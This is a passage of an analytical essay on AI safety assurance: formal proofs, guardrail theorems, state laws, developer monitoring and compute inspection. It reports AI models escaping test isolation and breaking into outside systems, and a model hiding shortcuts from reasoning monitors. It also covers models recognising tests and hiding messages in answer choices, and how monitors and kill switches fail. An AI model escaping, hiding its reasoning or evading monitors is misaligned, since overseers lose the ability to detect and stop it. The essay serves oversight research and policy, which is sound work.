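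A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in cryptographic code that a rival firm, Cryspen, had formally verified. By its account, two were in the mathematical specification and one was in a correctness proof that Cryspen had documented as complete. Cryspen had just written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. The two firms were quarreling openly and this is one side's version, but specification errors are to be expected, since a proof checker doesn't compare a specification with its intended meaning.

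Both cases involve software, where engineers can in principle inspect every instruction. In a 2024 critique of provable safety, Andrew Dickson argues that the difficulty is much greater once a proof has to cover physical events. He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive what a machine will do in the world.

Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of formal verification at its best. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of flaws in its own design. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk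 in place.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take nearly 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple. The 2022 simulation is old by computing standards, but faster machines alone are unlikely to close a gap that large soon.

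Omohundro disputes the premise about physics, arguing that the known laws of particle physics and gravity account for everything in ordinary human experience and that none of the remaining mysteries matters for AI safety in the near term. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the practical objection that knowing the laws that govern atoms doesn't let anyone calculate a cell's behavior fast enough to be useful.

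Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, makes the objection more general in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a proof holds only within a world model, someone has to show that the model matches the world, which may be as hard as the original safety problem. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly which dangers worry them and why those dangers might or might not arise.

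### Cautious models and narrow gates

Nora Ammann, now director of the Safeguarded AI programme, has answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds together, arguing mainly that a world model can be cautious without being exact. Suppose a machine is dangerous above 80 degrees and the model predicts only that its temperature will stay below 50. The true temperature might be 21 or 48, but either is safe. The proof only needs the model to allow for every real possibility, without predicting which one will happen.

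For viruses, Ammann suggests testing whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. This requires simulating a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres across rather than a whole body. Ammann argues that if none of the viral proteins could help the virus enter a cell, it can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

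Ammann's approach is much more promising than simulating a person from the atoms up. But the modeller must still show that the model is cautious enough. If the machine has a vent that nobody modelled and the vent jams, the temperature may reach 90. In the virus example, the list of surface proteins and the account of how they interact must be complete, and the specification must cover the right harm. A virus that infected only rice plants would pass Ammann's test and could still cause a famine.

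Ammann therefore wants the running system to have a monitor and a backup controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This criticism is a little unfair to Ammann, whose guarantee is explicitly conditional on the model. It applies better to the claim that proof makes a breach physically impossible, because a backup controller would then be unnecessary.

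Omohundro defends provable safety by narrowing what needs a proof. For a DNA synthesizer, the proof would only have to show that the machine prints nothing outside an approved list of sequences. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The approved list avoids that problem because the safety board that draws up the list judges which sequences are safe.

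Narrow physical properties can also have short proofs. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring. If nothing adds or removes energy, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, this proves without any simulation that the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point.

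Omohundro accepts that an intelligent system's detailed behaviour will probably be hard to predict, and proposes putting provable constraints on it instead. The comparison is with bridges, which engineers build from design rules and tables of material strengths. A proof assistant such as Lean could certify that a new design follows those rules. The certificate would be useful, but engineers trust the rules because of long experience with loads that don't adapt to the design, whereas an adversary adapts and may look for a way around the constraints.

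A safety proof may also not match the machine it is meant to cover. A buyer can check every line of a proof about a DNA synthesizer and still not know whether the one in the laboratory has the same circuits, or whether it has a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. Ammann would instead bind the proof to the machine with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Under either approach, the guarantee depends on continued checks of the machine after the proof is finished.

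### Harm to everyone else

Gates are easiest to specify when they protect the system they are attached to. Engineers can prove that a program never leaks its own password, because they have the program to analyze, but it is much harder to specify that the program will never damage somebody else's system.

Suppose an AI agent sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database server, and the server has a bug that nobody knows about. Each request is permitted, but together they trigger the bug and destroy the data. To rule this out, a safety proof would need an accurate model of that server and of every other system the agent might contact. A specification could forbid the agent to affect anything outside its own computer, but then the agent would be of little use. A looser specification could permit only requests that everyone believes are harmless, but it would have allowed these requests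 because nobody knew about the bug.

The same difficulty is worse for harm to a person's judgement. Dickson observes that an authentic photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so a rule against false statements would not prevent this. The developer also can't know whether a reader will keep a chatbot's answer private, post it to millions of people or put it in a political speech. The proof would need a model of whoever receives the answer.

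Ammann largely concedes this point, writing that these methods don't look promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They suit well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates emphasize such closed domains to argue that proof is feasible, but emphasize the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. The complaint somewhat weakens the case for proof as the only path, but it applies less to Ammann, who doesn't offer proof as a complete answer to AI risk.

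Even in a well-understood domain, a hostile AI might hide a message or some other influence in its choice among acceptable answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is correct and also the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. By contrast, if a delivery company would accept any of 1,024 schedules, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a longer series of choices can carry much more. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann suggests proving an upper limit on how much information the choice can carry. However, most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant has no single correct answer.

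Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building only tools, meaning systems that answer questions and take no actions of their own. Somebody will turn the tool into an agent with a short loop of code that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and repeats.

### Can an AI be safe, trusted and as capable as people?

Two recent papers make the more ambitious claim that certain kinds of safe AI are mathematically impossible, but both theorems are narrower than they sound.

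Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends heavily on how they define them:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* if people accept, as a scientific assumption, that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

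The proof uses a program, G, built around the AI, A. The simplest case assumes that A always gives an answer or says "don't know". G queries A about whether G eventually stops. If A answers that it does, G runs for ever, and if A gives any other response, G stops at once.

If A is safe, it can never answer that G stops, because that answer would make itself false. So A gives some other response, and G stops. For anyone who trusts A to be safe, this reasoning is a short proof that G stops. A human has therefore solved a problem that A can never solve, so A is not an AGI in the sense defined.

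The argument depends on A being trusted as well as safe. Someone with no grounds for thinking A is safe could not rule out that A would give the wrong answer and send G into its endless loop. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because a new program can then be built around the retrained system in the same way.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also weaken the definition of safety to let the AI state probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the truth. Even then, for any such AI that always finishes its work, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the AI must decline to answer when given that program.

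Safety here means never making a false claim, which has no direct connection with preventing harm. A gatekeeper that refuses whatever it can't verify satisfies the definition but loses some usefulness, as designers of gatekeepers already expect. The definition of AGI is also exceptionally demanding, since one contrived failure is enough to disqualify a system. People have a similar blind spot. A person who always tells the truth has to stay silent when asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", while an onlooker can correctly say no. Panigrahy and Sharan say that theirs is a worst-case result, and that a system subject to it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

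### Does a guardrail exist that no prompt can defeat?

The other claim concerns guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop an AI from answering dangerous requests. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the American standards agency, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In a June 2026 statement, NIST interpreted the proof to mean that some prompt will always get past an AI's rules.

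The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is more than n bits long". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so for any n, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

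Now suppose a checker could verify such statements for large n. Someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints the prompt it concerns. Say this program takes 10,000 bits plus the bits needed to write down n. If n is a million, that is 20 more bits, so a program of 10,020 bits has printed a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million. This is a contradiction, so for large enough n the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

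The proof establishes that some truths about forbidden prompts are beyond any checker. These truths concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can decide whether to block the prompt without that information. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the theorem. A system that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is a counterexample because no prompt can evade it. A system that accepts only 100 pre-approved questions is also a finite set of rules, and it could be quite useful for answering travellers' questions at a railway station.

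The practical conclusion is still plausible for chatbots that accept open-ended language, and Vassilev gives better reasons for it than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, attacks on current systems succeed very often, and nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^100 possible prompts 20 fragments long. These are good reasons to doubt any particular guardrail, but they don't prove that all guardrails must fail.

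### Does this favour monitoring?

NIST reads the result as support for continuous monitoring and updating rather than security measures installed once and left alone. Its programme calls for testers to look for weaknesses before attackers find them, developers to update the guardrails with each discovery, and organisations to be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

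This is sensible advice, but it doesn't give monitoring any mathematical advantage over prevention. Vassilev counts monitoring, auditing and logging among the guardrails. At any moment a monitor is also a finite set of rules, so if the theorem proved that a filter could be beaten, it would prove the same of a monitor. Updating replaces one finite set with another, to which the same theorem applies. Updating helps because attackers have to start again, whether they face a filter or a monitor. The argument therefore supports updating whether a government or company has chosen monitoring or prevention.

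Updating also works only if the defenders survive the first failure. A company can correct an insulting chatbot the same day, but if the failure is a released pathogen, the new rule comes too late to prevent the harm.

Pérez-Acle offers a more useful comparison, by asking what finite evidence can ever establish about a program with no time limit.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
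|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Observers can recognise every breach of a simple prohibition once it has happened, but watching can't show that the next step will be safe. When a program must keep a secret, even a breach can be impossible to confirm. If one copy of the program has published a line and the other has not, the second may be withholding it or may only be slow. An observer waiting for an answer likewise can't tell a long delay from a permanent one. Deadlines remove this difficulty in principle, but they require running the program for nearly the whole period.

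When a rule prohibits an act, the limits of monitoring complement those of proof. A proof can show in advance that particular programs are safe, but some safe programs will be left out. Monitoring can catch any forbidden act, but it can't show that a program will be safe in the future. A monitor that blocks a forbidden act as it is attempted also prevents it, but it still has to recognise the act, which is easy for "open this file" and hard for "mislead this person".

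Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules that a requirement is easiest to certify if the system can meet it by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. Once the record exists, nothing the system does later can undo its compliance. But the system could still do something terrible after publishing the record, so the rule is useful only to the extent that complying with it helps prevent the harm people are worried about.

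### Who writes the specification?

Tegmark and Omohundro would leave this task to humans and have society agree on the standards. They call for enormous work on the social design of the rules but say little about how billions of people who disagree about acceptable risk would reach agreement. Current practice is less democratic. According to Vassilev, the organisation hosting an AI decides which requests are unacceptable, because no universal definition exists.

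If the specification is wrong, the hardware will enforce the mistake. A drone with a proof that it never enters a certain area will stay out even when someone inside needs rescuing, unless the specification allows for that case. A human guard could make an exception, which a court could later forgive. Tegmark and Omohundro distrust human discretion because a powerful AI could corrupt whoever exercises it. But their scheme still relies on the people who write the specification and those who can change it, and they become the obvious targets.

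They recognize the danger of capture, in which a company bends its regulator to serve the company's own interests. They write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Yet their own proposal increases what a company could gain from capture. If all powerful hardware obeys one specification, whoever controls its wording could shut out competitors or political opponents everywhere. Monitoring only for invalid proofs would not detect this, because every proof would still pass the checker.

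A meta-contract could require a vote to change the specification, but choosing how many votes to require involves a trade-off that no proof can remove. Suppose nine trustees control the specification and a change needs five votes. An attacker who wins over five trustees can rewrite it. Requiring eight votes makes that much harder, but then any two trustees can block a correction, so a company that profits from a mistake in the specification needs to win over only two to keep it.

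## Watching AI developers and their running models

Nobody has proved that the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, are safe, so governments and companies mostly monitor them. Monitoring prevents harm only if someone notices a warning sign and tells a person with the power to act while action can still help. State laws and company practice cover different parts of this process and work at very different speeds.

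### What three American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the technology site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Paypers, a trade publication, adds in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

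New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold, so the fine alone won't deter a developer that expects to gain much more by staying silent.

Both laws rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would require regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

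An annual audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework for months, but it comes too late to interrupt a dangerous training run. Reporting deadlines bring information sooner, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Public oversight therefore depends on the company's own monitoring.

The rules are also weakest early in a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, and then for the risk that they evade oversight. Yet OpenAI's two best-documented escapes in 2026 happened during internal testing and training.

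### Approval before release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, so a developer can go ahead without first convincing a regulator that its model is safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that a regulator list the dangers it cares about and set a limit for each. A developer would have to show that its activities stayed below every limit, and would have to wait if the evidence was missing or ambiguous.

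Wasil and colleagues use nuclear power as one of their precedents. American reactor designs must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these figures only as illustrations, and they don't specify whether a limit applies to one model, one company or one year. The choice matters a lot because twenty models that each carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 would together carry a risk of about 2%.

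Testing alone could hardly support numbers this small. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model fails fewer than once in 100,000 uses. The developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, because 0.99999^300,000 is about 0.05. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it recognised that it was being tested. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes recognise tests.

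They therefore want evidence about a model's inner workings and training as well as its outputs. In one proposed exercise, a developer must tell two models apart by examining their internals. Both give identical answers on a chosen set of questions, but one follows its developer's instructions, while the other has learned to follow them only when it believes someone is watching. Passing would be much better evidence than many more good answers, but in 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that meaningfully strengthened the case for a frontier model's safety.

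They would also examine how the company operates, including its protection against theft, its safety culture and its emergency plans. Those plans could include a "kill switch" that lets a government halt a dangerous experiment. NIST's risk management framework, by contrast, is voluntary and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

OpenAI has since accepted part of the principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. But OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. A regulator who applied the 2024 proposal strictly might have to refuse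 every frontier model, at least for now. Supporters could reasonably reply that refusal is right when nobody can show that a model is safe.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would combine closer monitoring with a power for outsiders to stop a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

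Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposed rules. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or public release through a defined administrative process. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

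The plan also includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A much stronger new model would have to wait before helping to build its successors, which would give people time to study it. Another principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker form of some of this. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and reported that the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading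 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The difference between 14 days and 60 is a good argument for legislation. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and Amodei concedes that the public could be at risk if a single company defects. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Whatever the motive, the power to block training would fill a gap, because an evaluator who finds a danger today may be able to do little except publish the finding.

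### How OpenAI detects and stops a model

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after a failure in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, its models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so testers could see their full abilities. An internal service that the models had used became unstable and stopped on July 4. Staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

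In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 20, a research model found a gap in its training environment's isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, which may explain part of the delay.

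Detection worked well that day, but interruption worked badly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the arrangements that followed. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind several barriers, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. Monitors watch everything the models produce in research. If they detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and the job stops automatically.

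For other emergencies, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff can use to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the infrastructure that runs the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their experiments. If Control Room fails, output stops as well. An outage may therefore interrupt harmless research, but that is much better than leaving a dangerous job running with no way to stop it.

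The time saved matters most for large groups of agents. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes. If each agent took one action every five seconds, the group would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 18 million in two and a half hours. Even 70,000 actions are far more than a person could review, and the 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to intervene.

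Isolation becomes less useful as a model approaches release. OpenAI's employees use a new model before the public does, and the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before giving employees access, monitors all its output and runs filters against biological and cyber misuse. After public release, the company also searches for misuse across accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would, though by then the user may already have the harmful answer.

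The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring system added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work for about a sixth less.

OpenAI's employees also choose what to monitor, judge the alerts and decide when to resume, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Any employee may nominate an incident for publication, but if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. The company has published embarrassing material under this arrangement, including its account of the July break-in, which it called a "warning shot", but outsiders can't tell how much else it could have published.

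### How much the monitors can see

OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring has improved. It replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved, this time with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But somebody had already noticed the misbehaviour in those tasks, so the replay can't measure how often the monitor would miss something that nobody has yet recognised as a problem.

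Outside evaluators can look for such blind spots if companies give them enough information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has done the most visible work of this kind. After reading unredacted material, METR (2026) published reviews in March 2026 of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in the report that it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions at a company's request, except where noted.

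METR's October 2026 review of a later Anthropic report was much less reassuring. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

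Reassurance based on models' limited ability weakens as models improve. The Straits Times also reported METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so this reassurance may not last long.

METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The public learns very little from a clean review if reviewers would miss most dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous, and that reviewers wrongly raise the alarm about safe models 5% of the time. If reviewers detect nine in ten dangerous cases, a clean review lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 3%. If they detect only three in ten, the estimate falls to about 16%.

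Many monitors depend on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without comment, so OpenAI tests during training and before release how easily monitors can follow a model. A developer can easily damage this source of evidence. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

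Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is sensible, but companies don't always manage to follow it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both disclosures, which are good evidence that even a company that pushes for oversight has gaps in its own.

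### Visible, slow and reversible harm

Monitoring works best against harm that someone can see, interrupt and undo. The September escape largely met these conditions, since OpenAI saw it quickly and a few questions to a chatbot did little damage. Other dangers are harder to see, interrupt or undo.

| Danger | Can a monitor see it? | Is there time to stop it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
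| An agent leaves its test environment | Often, from its network activity | Sometimes, if staff can halt it quickly | Often, if it has done little outside |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Perhaps | Only until the copy is complete | No |
| A chatbot helps a user design a pathogen | Yes, if the provider checks the conversation | Only before the answer reaches the user | No |
| A model does subtly flawed safety research | Often not | Usually | Yes, until people build on the results |
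| Someone misuses a downloaded open-weight model | Not the developer | Not through the developer | It depends on the attack |

When harm can't be undone, a monitor has to block the dangerous step before it takes effect, as a gatekeeper does. But a monitor usually relies on trained judgement rather than a proof. That judgement can be mistaken, and a single mistake involving a pathogen may cause irreversible harm.

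Developers and governments can influence these conditions. Offline training makes an escape harder and gives staff more time to respond. A waiting period gives evaluators weeks to study a model before developers use it to speed up work on the next one. Not penalising a model's written reasoning helps keep its misbehaviour visible. Each of these measures restricts in advance what a developer or a model may do, so good monitoring depends on some prevention.

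Monitoring also depends on the developer's cooperation. METR can review only what a company shows it, and Control Room can stop only jobs that run on OpenAI's systems. A developer that secretly trains a powerful model will not file an incident report, so a regulator would have to find the developer some other way, perhaps from the chips it uses.

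## Checking how computing power is used

A regulator can count a developer's chips even if it distrusts the developer's reports. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in a building that needs a lot of electricity and cooling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a detailed scheme for checking training runs. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could produce chips advanced enough to train large models efficiently.

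Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries may keep their centrifuges if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how they use them.

A comparable system for AI requires registering chips, logging what they run, sorting that work into permitted and restricted kinds, re-running a sample of it, inspecting data centres, and searching for undeclared ones.

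### A design from 2023

In the first step of Shavit's scheme, governments would record each chip's identity as it left the production line and follow it through packaging and sale to its owner, who would report any resale or loss. This would give inspectors a directory of who owns which chips.

Each chip would keep a partial log of its own work. At random moments, its firmware (built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip, copy the part of the neural network in its memory to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of that copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one parameter changes the hash. The inspector needs only the hash, so the parameters stay with the owner.

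A fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the training broke a rule, so the owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and a series of saved copies of the whole model, known as checkpoints. When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector trains from the earlier checkpoint with the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. If a run has 1,000 such segments and the inspector repeats 20, the check uses 2% as much computing power as the training. The comparison has to allow for a small difference, because tiny variations in the hardware prevent even an honest repetition from matching exactly.

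Re-running could expose a company's most valuable secrets, so it would take place on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The company would first hand over only hashes of its transcript. It would then load the real data inside the cluster, where the inspector's programs could test the model and report whether it broke a rule, without showing anyone the data.

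Inspectors would also examine some chips by hand. A determined government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would find. The inspector could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the server to a neutral site. Refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

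Shavit presented all this as a design with open problems, the hardest of which was checking the transcript. Existing methods relied on rules of thumb, and researchers had already defeated some of them. There was also no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or modelling the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme leaves out small models, home computers and copies of finished models. This was partly on principle, since enforcing rules on home computers would mean policing what individuals do on their own machines.

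### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a forbidden training run uses a share f of the chips on the register, and examining any one of those chips would expose it. A chip picked at random misses the run with probability 1 − f. If the inspectors make n independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a run uses 1% of the chips, 459 checks give a 99% chance of catching it, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. Runs that use a smaller share need proportionately more checks.

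| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 |

The total number of chips matters indirectly, although it isn't in the formula, because it determines what share of the chips a run takes up. A run on 1,000 chips takes up 10% of a fleet of 10,000, so 44 checks are enough to detect it. In a fleet of ten million, the same run takes up 0.01%, and detecting it takes 46,050 checks. If an inspector recognises a chip used in the run only half the time, the effective share is halved, and detecting the run on 1% of the chips takes 919 checks.

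Shavit used a fuller version of the formula to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. The example assumes ten million chips, each capable of 3 × 10^15 operations a second, a legal limit of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and a training run that uses twice that many. Only the second half of that run is illegal, so only a snapshot from that half is evidence of a violation.

One chip would need about 38,200 days to do the illegal half of the run, so 1,273 chips, or 0.0127% of the world's stock, could finish it in 30 days. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5% of them would save none that month, which lowers the share of chips holding evidence to 0.0121%. Inspectors would then need to make about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared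 with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

That is a very small staff for a worldwide system, but the figure depends on a complete register and a reliable way to check transcripts, neither of which existed in 2023.

### Chips that nobody declared

The formula covers only chips that inspectors might pick. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips, all doing permitted work, while 2,000 others in an undeclared building train a forbidden model. The forbidden run's share of the register is zero, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0, even if inspectors examine all 100,000 registered chips.

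Finding missing chips is therefore a separate job. Inspectors can compare the register with factory output. If factories have shipped 102,000 chips and the register lists 100,000, inspectors know that 2,000 are missing, but not where they are. Shavit would hold the last recorded owner of a missing chip responsible. This could work well for new chips, but by 2023 chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands, and governments may be unable to find many of them. Older chips matter less as newer ones outperform them, but in the meantime they limit how small a training run anyone can promise to detect.

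Inspectors can also question employees and look for buildings with unusual power and cooling. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff could already make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. That is persuasive for known laboratories, but inspectors have to know where a site is, so governments would need their own sources of information about undeclared ones. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation.

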